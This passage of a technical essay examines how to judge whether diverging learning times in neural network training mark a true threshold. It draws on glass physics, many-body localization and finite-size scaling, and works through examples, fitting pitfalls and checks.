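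The size of this separation determines the learning time. The weights start with a component of about 1/√d along the useful direction. This component outgrows the others at a rate proportional to the gap g between the separate eigenvalue and the band (or between the eigenvalue and zero, if the whole band is above zero). With a learning rate η, it takes roughly ln(d)/(2ηg) steps to become large. For d = 5,000, that is about 43 steps when ηg is 0.1 and about 430 when it is 0.01. The gap shrinks to zero at the threshold, so the learning time becomes infinite there.

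Montanari and Wang prove their result about the loss but not their result about the neuron's escape. For the limit of many steps, the proof assumes that training in infinite dimension converges.

In the 5,000-dimensional runs mentioned earlier, the neuron learned nothing at 5 examples per dimension and needed about 300 steps at 10 and 100 at 15. Another run, at 17.5, took about 80 steps. An experimenter with only these runs and no theory could estimate the threshold by extrapolating 1/τ to zero. A straight line through the points at 10 and 15 reaches zero at 7.5. A line through the points at 15 and 17.5 reaches zero at 5, where the neuron failed to learn. A power law with a free exponent θ passes through all three points and puts the threshold at about 8.9, with θ near 0.65. The three estimates lie on both sides of 6.0, so these points cannot determine the threshold.

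The exponent θ is also uncertain. In the standard random-matrix model of an eigenvalue leaving a band, a signal of strength s above 1 produces an eigenvalue at s + 1/s, and the band ends at 2. The gap between them, (s − 1)²/s, grows as the square of the distance from the threshold, so θ would be 2. If the eigenvalue has already left the band when it crosses zero, the relevant gap grows linearly and θ is 1. The runs at 10 and 15 give a threshold of 7.5 with θ = 1 and 3.2 with θ = 2.

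Each time is also approximate and comes from a single run. If the run at 10 had taken 250 steps, the line through it and the run at 15 would reach zero at 6.7. If it had taken 350, the line would reach zero at 8.0. The runs at 10 and 15 used a learning rate of 0.5, but the run at 17.5 used the settings of another experiment, where the rate was apparently 1.5, so its 80 steps may not be comparable with the other times. A reliable estimate would need many seeds at a single learning rate and several values between 6 and 10.

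The theoretical threshold is also extrapolated in time, from values that rise toward a limit as the number of steps grows. Montanari and Wang calculate that a useful downhill direction requires 4.35 examples per dimension at the start and 5.85 after 10 steps, and a curve fitted to the first 25 steps gives a limit of about 6.05. For another activation function, which is nearly quadratic around zero, the values are 2.0 at the start, 3.2 after 10 steps and 3.6 in the limit. As the neuron fits its training examples, the curvature around it becomes less informative about the hidden direction.

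In moderate dimensions, the early steps and the escape are not clearly separate, so a neuron may start to escape while the requirement is still below 6 examples per dimension. This lowers the measured threshold, whereas a limited training budget raises it. Both effects could be present in the main test of the theory, where the success rate over 60 runs per setting rises from near zero to near one at about 6 examples per dimension. Those runs ended after at most 1,000 steps, or sooner if the correlation changed by less than 0.01 over 500 steps, which can cut off a run on a plateau. The result agrees closely with the theory, but the two errors may partly cancel.

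### Fits to larger sets of runs

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, applied the full method to the same task with a much wider network. Each hidden neuron squares its input, and there are at least as many hidden neurons as input dimensions. They prove that such a network always reaches zero training loss, though it may have learned a wrong function that fits the same examples. A counting argument puts the threshold for ruling out wrong functions at 2 − 1/d examples per dimension, where d is the number of input dimensions. They prove the limiting value of 2 for large d. Below this value, wrong solutions almost certainly exist, and above it, the probability that the right solution is the only one stays above zero.

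To find the threshold from training times, the researchers recorded when the loss on new data fell to 0.00001 and fitted a power law with a free exponent to these times.

| Input dimension d | Predicted threshold | Fitted threshold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.94 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| 32 | 1.97 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 |

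The fitted thresholds are accurate to within about 0.4, which is enough to rule out a threshold of 1 or 4. They are much less reliable for measuring how the threshold depends on dimension. The fitted value rises by 0.8 from the smallest network to the largest, while the predicted value rises by only 0.2, and the intervals for the two largest dimensions begin at or just above the prediction. Without the theory, a reader might conclude that the threshold keeps growing with dimension.

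Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain that larger networks take longer to reach the mark, so the runs that finish are farther from the threshold and the curve has to be extrapolated farther. They say this widens the confidence intervals, but the intervals do not widen steadily, since the one for d = 16 is the narrowest of the four. The upward drift of the estimates is the clearer warning, because a confidence interval measures the scatter around the fitted curve, not the error from fitting the wrong curve.

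Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, used the method where no theory predicts the threshold. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next chord in 80 of Bach's chorales, which contain 4,597 chord transitions. The control parameter was the width, the number of neurons in each layer. Because they lowered the learning rate during training, they measured time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

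For each number of layers, 1/τ was almost linear in the width. Hertz and Tyrcha fitted slightly curved lines and extended them to 1/τ = 0 to estimate the critical width. For a training loss of 0.01, which corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy, the critical width was about 110 with one layer, 64 with two and 36 with five. Most of these results come from single runs, but the points lie close to smooth curves, and a different set of chorales gave similar results for two layers. A long run below the critical width, with two layers of width 30, also supports the extrapolation. The loss fell more and more slowly, and the fitted curve levels off at about 0.13, far above 0.01.

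An infinite learning time at one chosen loss is weak evidence of a transition. If the final loss decreases smoothly with width and never reaches zero, the time τ to reach a loss of 0.01 still becomes infinite at the width where the final loss is exactly 0.01. If the loss also approaches its final value as 1/t, then 1/τ falls linearly to zero near that width. The loss in Hertz and Tyrcha's two-layer networks behaved roughly this way, approaching its final value as a power of time with an exponent of 0.83 near the critical width and 1.16 above it.

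A true transition requires the final loss to reach zero at a finite width. Hertz and Tyrcha therefore repeated the procedure for losses from 0.1 down to 0.01 and extrapolated the critical widths to zero loss. The critical widths lay roughly on a straight line for one and two layers, but the results for five layers were unclear. This second extrapolation is hard to check because the noise in SGD keeps the loss from reaching zero. They repeated the two-layer experiment with noiseless gradient descent and a different loss function and saw the same pattern, at least down to a loss of 0.01.

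If the transition is real, it is a capacity threshold for memorizing the chorales. The loss on held-out chorales reached its minimum early and then rose, so the critical width is not the width at which a network learns Bach's harmony.

### Slowdowns that depend on the architecture

Learning time may diverge because of how a network represents a function, even when the function itself is easy to learn from the same data. Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues (2026) solved such a case exactly in *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models*. A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To do this, it has to learn the score, a function that gives the direction to change a noisy example to make it more probable.

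The training data are snapshots of a fluctuating field in a box with sides of length L. A parameter m plays the role of temperature. At m = 0, the field has a true phase transition, with fluctuations as large as the box. The correct score for this field is a linear function, so a single linear layer can represent it exactly.

During training, the layer learns each wavelength of the field separately. Long waves fluctuate strongly near the transition and produce large gradients, so training is unstable unless the learning rate is small. When the data contain almost no added noise, the largest stable rate is 2(m² + (2π/L)²). At m = 0, this is about 0.2 for L = 20 and about 0.002 for L = 200. Short waves produce weak gradients, so at these rates the layer needs a number of steps proportional to L² to learn them.

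A fixed training budget creates an apparent threshold in m. In a very large box, the formula of Del Bono and colleagues gives a relative error in the score below one half after 500 epochs only when m is above about 0.17. After 50,000 epochs, this threshold falls to about 0.017. The learning times, if extrapolated, become infinite at m = 0, where the data do have a phase transition. But in a box of any finite size, the layer eventually learns the correct score even at m = 0. The infinite learning time therefore reflects a transition in the data rather than a limit on what the network can learn.

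When Del Bono and colleagues replaced the single linear layer with two, the training time grew as log L instead of L². Two linear layers in a row still compute a linear function, so the extra layer doesn't let the network represent anything new. If L increases from 100 to 1,000, training takes 100 times as long with one layer but about 1.5 times as long with two. With one layer, the time also grows more slowly, in proportion to L, if the optimizer uses momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Adam and Adagrad, which adjust the step size for each weight, did not converge to the correct score in the same setting.

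Changing the architecture or the optimizer therefore tests whether the data or the task is causing the slowdown. If another network learns quickly from the same data at the same value of the control parameter, neither can be the cause. If the slowdown remains, the result is less informative, because the two networks may have the same weakness.

The test works for thresholds as well as for learning times. In the task with output z², the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension for one GeLU neuron and 3.6 for the nearly quadratic neuron. In Montanari and Wang's experiments, the threshold for a network of five GeLU neurons was about 3.5. The wide network of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues needs only about 2 examples per dimension, even though it has to recover the function exactly and the others only need to reach a correlation of 0.5. The only limit that comes from the task itself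 is 0.5 examples per dimension, below which no method can find the hidden direction in high dimensions.

### Errors in the extrapolation

Learning times measured over a short range can fit a power law well even if there is no threshold. Suppose the true learning time is e^(5/x), which is finite for every positive x. Such times occur when noise has to carry a network over a barrier whose height grows as 1/x. The learning time is 28 at x = 1.5, 55 at 1.25 and 148 at 1. A power law fits all three points exactly, with θ close to 2 and a threshold at x = 0.61, but the true learning time at 0.61 is finite, about 3,600.

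One more run, at x = 0.75, would expose the mistake, because the power law predicts a time of about 1,160 and the true time is 786. This run takes five times as long as the longest of the other three. In general, the runs closest to the suspected threshold are the most useful for choosing between formulas, but they also take the longest. Physicists have had the same problem with the viscosity of liquids that cool into glass, where formulas with and without a finite transition temperature fit many of the same measurements.

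The distances from the threshold, x − x_c, should span a large factor. In the three runs on z², they go from 4 to 11.5 if the threshold is 6, a factor of less than three. Even many runs in such a narrow range may not be enough to determine the exponent and the threshold separately, because a higher exponent with a lower threshold gives nearly the same curve.

Leaving out unfinished runs causes a bias that more seeds will not remove. Suppose the true threshold is at x = 1 and an experimenter trains five seeds at each of two values. At x = 2, the runs take 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps. At x = 1.5, they take twice as long, from 200 to 3,200 steps. With a training budget of 2,000 steps, the slowest run at x = 1.5 does not finish. If the experimenter averages only the finished runs, the mean times are 620 steps at x = 2 and 750 at x = 1.5, and the line through the values of 1/τ reaches zero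 at x = −0.9. The experimenter would conclude that there is no threshold at any positive x.

The median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the runs finish. Here the medians are 400 and 800 steps, which put the threshold at exactly 1. The experimenter only needs to know that the unfinished run takes longer than 2,000 steps. But if half of the runs fail to finish, the median is also unknown, and the experimenter has to train longer or leave out that value of x.

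Experimenters can sometimes tell from the loss curves which unfinished runs would eventually succeed. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues noticed that the training loss falls exponentially while the loss on new data stays high in runs heading for a wrong solution, whereas both losses fall together, roughly as 1/t², in runs heading for the right one. They therefore counted a run as a failure only when the loss on new data was vastly larger than the training loss. To check the rule, they followed 1,000 runs with d = 4 and 7 examples, comparing the losses at three training lengths, each ten times the last. Such a rule requires knowing how successful and failed runs behave, so experimenters have to establish it again for each task.

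Finally, the learning time can become infinite as the learning rate approaches a critical value. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) studied a network with one hidden linear layer in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. If the network is very wide, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures the curvature of the loss at the start. When ηλ is just below 2, this factor is close to −1, so the error changes sign at every step and hardly shrinks. With λ = 1, halving the error takes about 7 steps at a learning rate of 1.9, 69 steps at 1.99 and 693 steps at 1.999. The learning time grows as 1/|η − 2/λ|, a power law with an exponent of −1 (θ = 1).

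Yet the network can also learn at rates above 2/λ. The error first grows for a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width, which moves the weights to a region of lower curvature, where the error shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase. It extends up to a learning rate of 4/λ in their model and about 12/λ in their experiments with ReLU networks. Above that, training diverges. Extrapolating the learning times would correctly locate a change at 2/λ, since the network ends up in a flatter part of the loss above that rate, but 2/λ is not the rate at which learning becomes impossible.

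The same slowdown can appear when the experimenter varies something other than the learning rate. Suppose the initial curvature is x/10, where x is the control parameter, and the learning rate is fixed at 0.2. Learning becomes very slow around x = 100, where ηλ is 2, and 1/τ falls linearly to zero as x approaches 100 from below. At a learning rate of 0.1, the slowdown is at x = 200.

Repeating the experiment at half the learning rate is a simple way to check whether the step size causes the slowdown. Away from a step-size instability, halving a small learning rate roughly doubles every learning time τ, so the point where 1/τ reaches zero stays the same. If that point moves in inverse proportion to the learning rate, the slowdown probably comes from the step size. A smaller shift is harder to interpret because some true thresholds also depend on the learning rate, including the one that Montanari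 and Wang predict for a single neuron.

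## Slow dynamics mistaken for a phase in glasses and disordered quantum systems

Since the 1920s, physicists who study glass have extrapolated its relaxation times to a point where they become infinite, and they still disagree about whether a phase transition occurs there. A newer dispute concerns disordered quantum systems that seem never to reach thermal equilibrium. In both cases, a material appeared to enter a new phase, but the boundary of that phase moved when researchers waited longer or studied larger systems.

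### The glass transition temperature

A liquid becomes a glass if it cools too fast to crystallize. Its molecules stay disordered but rearrange more and more slowly, until the material no longer flows on any timescale observable in a laboratory. *Physics and chemistry perspectives on three unsolved problems in glass science* (Dyre and Ediger, 2026) reports that the relaxation time grows by 12 to 15 orders of magnitude during this slowdown.

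Physicists conventionally define the glass transition temperature, T_g, as the temperature at which a liquid's viscosity reaches 10¹² pascal-seconds, about 10¹⁵ times that of water (*Theoretical perspective on the glass transition and amorphous materials*, 2010). At T_g the relaxation time is a few minutes, comparable to the time a typical experiment allows for cooling. Below T_g the molecules rearrange too slowly to stay in equilibrium as the temperature falls, so the liquid's structure freezes. For this reason *Temperature Dependence of Structural Relaxation in Glass-Forming Liquids and Polymers* classes T_g as kinetic in origin and not as a phase transition.

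Slower cooling gives the molecules more time to rearrange, which lowers T_g. Researchers find T_g by plotting a property such as heat content against temperature and locating the point where the straight line for the liquid meets the one for the glass. *Cooling rate effects in amorphous Silica* used this method in computer simulations, where cooling is extremely fast, and found that T_g shifted by about 300 K when the cooling rate changed by a factor of about 30. Extrapolated to laboratory rates, the same data give a shift of only about 5 K for each tenfold change in rate, which agrees well with typical measurements.

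The shift shrinks because the relaxation time rises so steeply at low temperatures. The usual description is the Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann formula,

τ = τ₀·e^(B/(T − T₀)),

in which the relaxation time τ becomes infinite at the temperature T₀. Consider an invented liquid with τ₀ = 10⁻¹² seconds, B = 1,612 K and T₀ = 200 K, and suppose it falls out of equilibrium when τ equals the time available.

| Time available | Liquid falls out of equilibrium at |
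|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 375 K |
| 10⁻⁷ seconds | 340 K |
| 100 seconds | 250 K |
| 1,000 seconds | 247 K |
| 3 years | 235 K |
| 20 million years | 226 K |
| Unlimited | 200 K |

The first row is typical of simulations and the third of laboratory experiments. An experimenter who doubled the time from 100 to 200 seconds would see the boundary move by only about 1 K and might conclude that it was fixed, although it would still be 49 K above its limit. The apparent threshold of the two-weight network approached its limit much faster, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the training budget.

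### Is there a transition underneath?

If the formula holds down to T₀, a true transition lies below T_g. Another argument for a transition does not depend on relaxation times. A supercooled liquid loses entropy faster than a crystal does as both cool, and for many liquids the extrapolated entropies become equal well above absolute zero. Below that temperature, the number of ways to arrange the liquid's molecules would have to fall below one, which is impossible, so something must change first. One candidate is a second-order transition to an "ideal glass". Dyre and Ediger note that no experiment has reached this point, because every liquid falls out of equilibrium first.

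Hecksher and colleagues, in *Little evidence for dynamic divergences in ultraviscous molecular liquids* (2008), tested the formula on some of the most accurate relaxation times available, from 42 organic liquids just above T_g. They found no compelling evidence that the relaxation time diverges at a finite temperature, since formulas without such a divergence fitted the data as well. *Probing large viscosities* shows two sets of data for the liquid squalane, each with an excellent fit, and notes that extending measurements to lower temperatures often lowers the fitted T₀ significantly. This shift makes the fitted T₀ poor evidence for a real threshold.

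For the invented liquid, the parameters A, D and n in the formula τ = A·e^((D/T)ⁿ), which gives a finite relaxation time at every temperature above absolute zero, can be chosen to match the Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann formula at 250, 275 and 300 K. Over this range the relaxation time changes by a factor of ten million, yet the two formulas never differ by more than about 15%. At 235 K the Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann formula gives a relaxation time of about three years, and the other formula gives about four months. Choosing between them therefore requires either very precise measurements or very long experiments.

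Zhao, Simon and McKenna, in *Using 20-million-year-old amber to test the super-Arrhenius behaviour*, measured relaxation in naturally aged Dominican amber far below its nominal glass transition. The relaxation times grew less steeply than the classical picture predicts, which is evidence against a divergence in that material. Whether relaxation times diverge in glasses in general remains open, partly because direct measurements stop at viscosities of about 10¹⁸ pascal-seconds, according to *Glass Transition, Crystallization of Glass-Forming Melts, and Entropy*.

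Near a continuous transition, the distance over which molecules influence one another, called the correlation length, should also grow without limit. Dyre and Ediger report that most measures of this distance grow on cooling, but typically to only five to eight molecular diameters. Simulations of the Ising magnet, by contrast, easily reach correlation lengths orders of magnitude larger than the lattice spacing. Some experiments near surfaces suggest effects beyond 100 nanometres, but others contradict them.

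### Aging and faster algorithms

A glass keeps changing after it has stopped flowing. Barrat and Berthier (2022), in *Computer simulations of the glass transition and glassy materials*, describe how its energy drifts slowly and its response to a disturbance depends on its age, the time since cooling. In the simplest case the relaxation time is proportional to the age, so a glass ten times older takes ten times as long to rearrange. This behaviour, called aging, shows that the glass has not reached equilibrium, even if its energy looks constant on an ordinary plot.

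Simulations that follow the real motion of molecules cover only about the first five orders of magnitude of the slowdown, as Berthier and Reichman (2023) explain in *Modern computational studies of the glass transition*. The swap Monte Carlo algorithm can reach equilibrium faster because it also lets distant particles of different types trade places. Real molecules cannot do this, but the algorithm accepts or rejects each swap by a rule that preserves the correct equilibrium probabilities. The swaps can bypass barriers, so the algorithm can prepare simulated glasses equivalent to ones cooled as slowly as in a laboratory.

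Swap Monte Carlo separates what the equilibrium state is from how long the natural dynamics take to reach it. Changing a network's optimizer, as in the experiments with diffusion models, is a looser version of the same test, because the new optimizer may not have the same long-run state. A skill that appears under one optimizer may therefore never appear under another, however long training continues.

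### Many-body localization

An isolated system of many interacting particles normally reaches thermal equilibrium on its own. Its parts exchange energy until their behavior depends only on a few overall quantities, such as the total energy, and not on the initial arrangement. In 1958 Philip Anderson showed that disorder can prevent this for quantum particles that do not interact, by trapping each one near its starting point. Many-body localization is the proposal that strong disorder also prevents thermal equilibrium when the particles do interact.

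The standard model is a chain of L quantum spins. Neighbouring spins interact with strength 1, and each spin sits in a random magnetic field between −W and W. The control parameter W sets the strength of the disorder. In experiments and simulations, researchers often start with an alternating pattern and track how much of it survives. In a Munich experiment with atoms held by laser light, part of the pattern survived under strong disorder for as long as the researchers could observe it.

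Sierant, Lewenstein and colleagues distinguish a localized "regime" from a localized "phase" in *Many-Body Localization in the Age of Classical Computing* (2024). A finite system in the regime fails to reach equilibrium during a finite observation, while a system in the phase fails to do so even in the limit of infinite size and time. They warn that the observation time has to grow with the system at the right rate. If a disturbance spreads by diffusion, a chain ten times longer needs a hundred times as long to reach equilibrium. Someone who watched it for only ten times as long could wrongly conclude that it never would.

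Physicists can avoid waiting for a chain to evolve by calculating its energy levels, which determine its behaviour at all times, but exact calculations are feasible only up to about 26 spins. One common statistic is the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps between levels. Its average is about 0.53 in a chain that thermalizes and 0.39 in a localized one. When physicists plot this average against W for several chain lengths, the curves cross, and a standard scaling analysis puts the transition at about W = 3.7.

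*Many-body localization* (Zakrzewski, 2026) explains why few specialists now trust this number. The crossing point moves to stronger disorder as the chain grows, and the fitted exponent is 0.9, although a general bound for disordered chains requires it to be more than 2. Extrapolating another sign of the crossover to infinite length gives a critical disorder of about 5.5, while an analysis of rare resonances that span the whole chain gives around 20.

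### The case for slow thermalization

Until 2019, most physicists in the field accepted that the localized phase was real. Šuntajs, Bonča and colleagues (2019) then compared two timescales in *Quantum chaos challenges many-body localization*. The Thouless time is how long a chain takes to start behaving like a generic thermalizing system. In their data it grew as e^(W/Ω)·L², with Ω about 0.29 for the standard chain. The Heisenberg time, the inverse of the average gap between energy levels, roughly doubles with each added spin. A chain looks localized when its Thouless time exceeds its Heisenberg time.

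The Heisenberg time doubles with every added spin, so it eventually overtakes the Thouless time, which grows as L², however strong the disorder. If the pattern continues, every sufficiently long chain thermalizes. Setting the two times equal gives a boundary that rises by at most about 0.2 in W for each added spin, and Šuntajs and colleagues found a roughly linear drift. The Heisenberg time is like a training budget that depends on the size of the system, so chains of different lengths also have different budgets. But Šuntajs and colleagues fitted the Thouless time's exponential growth with W for this chain only between W = 1 and W = 2, and they cautioned that such small chains could not settle what happens in an infinite one.

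In *Dynamical obstruction to localization in a disordered spin chain*, Sels and Polkovnikov (2020) measured how strongly the chain's quantum states respond to a tiny change in the field on one spin. In chains of 12 to 18 spins, the response peaked at a disorder strength W between 2 and 4, and the peak moved to stronger disorder as the chain grew. The curves also became sharper, which could suggest a transition near W = 4.5, but Sels and Polkovnikov considered it premature to conclude this.

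Their reason is that a spin's memory of its initial direction fades as the logarithm of time over a wide range of disorder. The memory falls by the same amount each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, so it must eventually run out. At the rate they measured, this would happen after time had grown by a factor of about e^(7W), whatever the chain's length. For W = 10, a chain would need roughly 100 spins for its Heisenberg time to be that long. Shorter chains would look localized even if the infinite chain thermalized. The argument depends on the measured rate staying the same in chains much longer than 18 spins.

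### Replies and the present state of the dispute

Critics applied the same analysis to Anderson's model of non-interacting particles, which is known to have a localized phase in three dimensions. In small samples, its Thouless time scales in the same misleading way. The pattern breaks down in larger samples, and Zakrzewski notes that the longest disordered spin chains that computers can handle also begin to depart from it. Another argument against localization was that fluctuations in the number of particles on each side of a chain grow, though extremely slowly. Researchers later found the same growth in a model constructed to be localized.

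A different control shows that numerical methods can locate a true localization transition. In the Quantum Sun model, a small chaotic core interacts with outer spins at a strength that decays exponentially with distance. The predicted transition is at a decay factor of 1/√2 (about 0.71). Calculations find it close to this value, with very little drift as system size increases, so drift is not inevitable in such calculations. Zakrzewski questions how much a model built to have this transition can reveal about ordinary chains.

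Observing long chains over time has not settled the matter either. In simulations at W = 10, the surviving pattern decays as t^(−β), with β about 0.00035. Between times 100 and 1,500, the range of the fit, the pattern loses about 0.1%. If β stayed constant, the pattern would eventually vanish, but halving it would require multiplying the time by about 10⁸⁶⁰. If β slowly fell towards zero, some of the pattern could last forever. The simulations show neither a clear fall in β nor a dependence on size, and they cannot run long enough to distinguish the two cases.

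Scardicchio and Sondhi still regarded the existence of the phase as unsettled in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (September 2026). De Roeck, Giacomin, Huveneers and Prośniak proved the weaker result that heat does not diffuse normally in a family of strongly disordered chains, because rare localized stretches block its flow. Scardicchio and Sondhi checked this mechanism numerically in chains of up to 32 spins and found that such stretches were far more common than the proof requires, by six to seven orders of magnitude at the weakest couplings they could compare. The proof leaves open whether heat still spreads more slowly than by diffusion and eventually brings the chain to equilibrium.

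### Checks for training experiments

The glass example suggests spacing training budgets by factors of ten. If a threshold drifts with the logarithm of the budget, doubling the number of steps may shift it by less than the variation between seeds. As a separate check, an experimenter can lower the weight decay gradually during a run, repeat the run while lowering it ten times more slowly, and see whether the skill appears at the same weight decay.

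Near a threshold, starting one run below the long-run state and another above it puts bounds on that state. In the two-weight network with a weight decay of 0.5 and a feature of strength 0.51, the long-run learned strength is 0.01. After a time of 100, a network that started at one millionth has reached only 0.000007, while one that started at 0.5 has fallen to 0.0115, so at least one of them has not converged. After a time of 1,000, both are at 0.0100. For a larger network, the second run could start from weights that already have the skill and train them further under the conditions in which new networks fail to learn it. If the two runs never meet, a barrier may separate them, and the experimenter still has to find out which solution is better.

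An experimenter can test for aging by saving the weights after several waiting times and measuring how quickly the network's outputs change after each one. In a network that has converged, the rate of change does not depend on the waiting time. At the exact threshold of the two-weight network, where the strength falls as 1/(2t), each halving takes as long as all the training before it, as in a simple aging glass. The learning rate must stay constant during the test, because a schedule that lowers it will make any network appear to age. Some researchers have proposed that grokking is a form of glassy relaxation, and if so, networks that grok should also show aging.

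Besides comparing fits with and without a divergence, an experimenter can follow the critics in the localization dispute and test the whole analysis on a network whose long-run state is known. The two-weight network without weight decay has no threshold, so if the experimenter finds one there, the same method can't be trusted to find one in a transformer.

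## Testing a transition by varying system size and training time

Physicists use finite-size scaling to judge whether a steep change would become a true singularity in an infinite system. They compare several finite systems and ask how the results change with size. The method normally assumes that every system has converged. Networks in training experiments often haven't converged, but physicists have a version of the method that treats time as a second variable.

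### Four tests on a magnet

The two-dimensional Ising magnet, a square grid of L by L spins, is the usual teaching example because theorists know its critical temperature exactly (2.26919, in units of the coupling between neighbours).

The simplest test is whether the curves steepen as the system grows. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) plots the squared magnetization against temperature for grids of several sizes. As the grid's side length L increases, the squared magnetization falls to zero as 1/L² above the critical temperature and settles at a nonzero value below it, so the curve gets steeper near the critical temperature. In a crossover, the steepening stops once the system is much larger than the distance over which its parts influence one another.

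A sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) fitted to results from one system size doesn't show whether the curve would approach a jump as the system grows. For example, the magnetization of the long one-dimensional chain of spins from the first section rises through zero field with a slope of about 403. A block of 403 spins that always point the same way as each other has the same slope. At a field of 0.001, the chain's magnetization is 0.37 and the block's is 0.38, and a sigmoid fits both curves well. But the block's curve approaches a jump as the block grows, and the chain's never does. Doubling the number of spins in each reveals the difference, because the block's slope doubles while the chain's stays at about 403.

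The second test uses the Binder cumulant, a number that describes the shape of the order parameter's distribution:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over many independent samples of the order parameter m. In a large ordered magnet, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. In a large disordered magnet, m follows a bell curve around zero, so ⟨m⁴⟩ is three times ⟨m²⟩² and U is 0. At the transition, the distribution of m has the same shape at every system size and only its width changes. The width cancels in the ratio ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩², so U is the same for every size and the curves of U for different sizes cross there.

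*A model project for reproducible papers* (2014) does this for grids from 8 to 256 spins wide. Extrapolating the crossings to infinite size gives a critical temperature of 2.26934 ± 0.00006. Some drift is normal because small systems deviate from the simple theory. The test fails if the curves do not cross, or if the crossings keep moving with no sign of a limit, as they did for the disordered quantum chains in the previous section.

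The third test uses the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push. It is proportional to the number of spins times the variance of |m|, and it peaks near the transition. In the two-dimensional Ising magnet, the peak grows as L^(7/4), so it becomes about 3.4 times as high each time L doubles. In a crossover, the peak levels off, though again only once the systems are large enough.

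The last test is data collapse, which checks whether the curves for all sizes coincide after suitable rescaling. They should coincide near a continuous transition, because temperature T and size L should matter there only through the combination (T − T_c)·L^(1/ν), where the exponent ν sets how fast the transition region shrinks as L grows. Fitting grids from 64 to 512 spins wide, *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* obtains a critical temperature of 2.26921 ± 0.00002 and a ν of 0.9985 (the exact value is 1). Adding the grid of width 32 roughly doubles the misfit and makes the estimated critical temperature about three error bars too high.

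A collapse can fail because the curves do not overlap, or because they overlap too easily, for many different choices of T_c and ν. *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections* warns that data "can sometimes be shoehorned into collapse" with the wrong parameters.

At a first-order transition, the Binder cumulant develops a negative dip that deepens with system size, and the distribution of the energy splits into two peaks, one for each phase. Canossa explains that the states between the peaks become exponentially rarer in larger systems because they contain boundaries between the phases, which raise the free energy. Signs of a first-order transition can appear only in large systems. For a magnet with competing interactions, *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* reports that the peak of the specific heat seems to grow as L^1.2 up to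 a width L of about 64, and starts to approach the expected L² growth only at larger widths.

### Adding training time

When a system has not converged, its order parameter depends on the control parameter x, the size N and the time t. Near a continuous transition the three should combine as

m(x, N, t) = N^(−a) · F((x − x_c)·N^b, t/N^z)

where x_c is the threshold, a and b are exponents, and F is the same function for every size. The exponent z says how fast the convergence time at the threshold grows with size. *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* uses forms of this type for systems with a state they can enter but never leave, like the state u = 0 of the two-weight network.

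If t is much larger than N^z, the second argument stops mattering and the ordinary tests apply. If t is much smaller than N^z, the size stops mattering, and time takes its place:

m(x, t) = t^(−a/z) · f((x − x_c)·t^(b/z))

*Short-time critical dynamics* (Schülke) shows this second regime in a three-dimensional Ising magnet that starts fully ordered at its critical temperature. Over 1,000 updates of the whole grid, the magnetization decays along the same curve for grids from 32 to 256 spins wide, except that the smallest grid deviates slightly after about 300 updates. The curves match while the spins have not yet had time to influence one another across the grid.

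Between the two regimes, curves measured at different N but the same t are not comparable, because the ratio t/N^z changes with N. In the earlier example of diffusion along a chain, z is 2.

Setting the training time according to system size can even produce a false crossing. This happens in the earlier example of a two-weight network without weight decay, if it starts from 1/d and trains for a time of 10·ln d. For a feature of strength 0.05, the learned strength is 0.048 whether d is a million or a trillion. For a feature of strength 0.04, the learned strength is 0.024 when d is a million and 0.004 when d is a trillion. For a feature of strength 0.06, it is almost exactly 0.06 at both sizes. The curves steepen with size and cross at a feature strength of about 0.05, even though the network would eventually learn every feature if training continued.

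### A threshold from two unfinished runs

An experimenter can find a true threshold without waiting for convergence by varying the training time. The two-weight network follows du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u), and with a weight decay λ of 0.5 its threshold is at s = 0.5. To find this threshold, the experimenter starts the network from u = 1, well above its long-run state, stops training at two different times, and multiplies the learned strength u by the time at each stop.

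| Feature strength s | u·t at t = 10 | u·t at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.15 |

Below the threshold, u decays exponentially and u·t falls towards zero. Above it, u settles at a positive value and u·t keeps growing. At the threshold, u decays as 1/(2t), so u·t approaches one half. The two curves therefore cross close to the threshold, at about s = 0.4995. The curves for t = 100 and t = 1,000 cross within 0.00001 of the threshold.

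Neither run in the table has converged. At s = 0.51, the network's strength is still 0.053 at t = 10, above its long-run value of 0.01. A plot of u itself at that time rises gently from 0.043 to 0.053 across the table and shows no sign of a threshold.

The factor of t comes from the 1/t decay at the threshold, which also occurs in several physical systems. *Fermionic field theory for directed percolation in (1+1) dimensions* gives an equation of the same form for particles that multiply and die out, in an approximation that ignores local fluctuations. *Non-equilibrium universality in the dynamics of dissipative cold atomic gases* (2014) derives the same decay for a similar transition in a gas of excited atoms.

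An experimenter who does not know the exponent can look for the value of s at which u falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in time. Over two successive tenfold increases, the factors are 9.6 and 10.0 at s = 0.50, but 4.6 and 1.15 at s = 0.51. Schülke describes the same search in a magnet whose spins have three possible values. The search gives a critical coupling of 1.0055 ± 0.0008, compared with the exact value of 1.00505.

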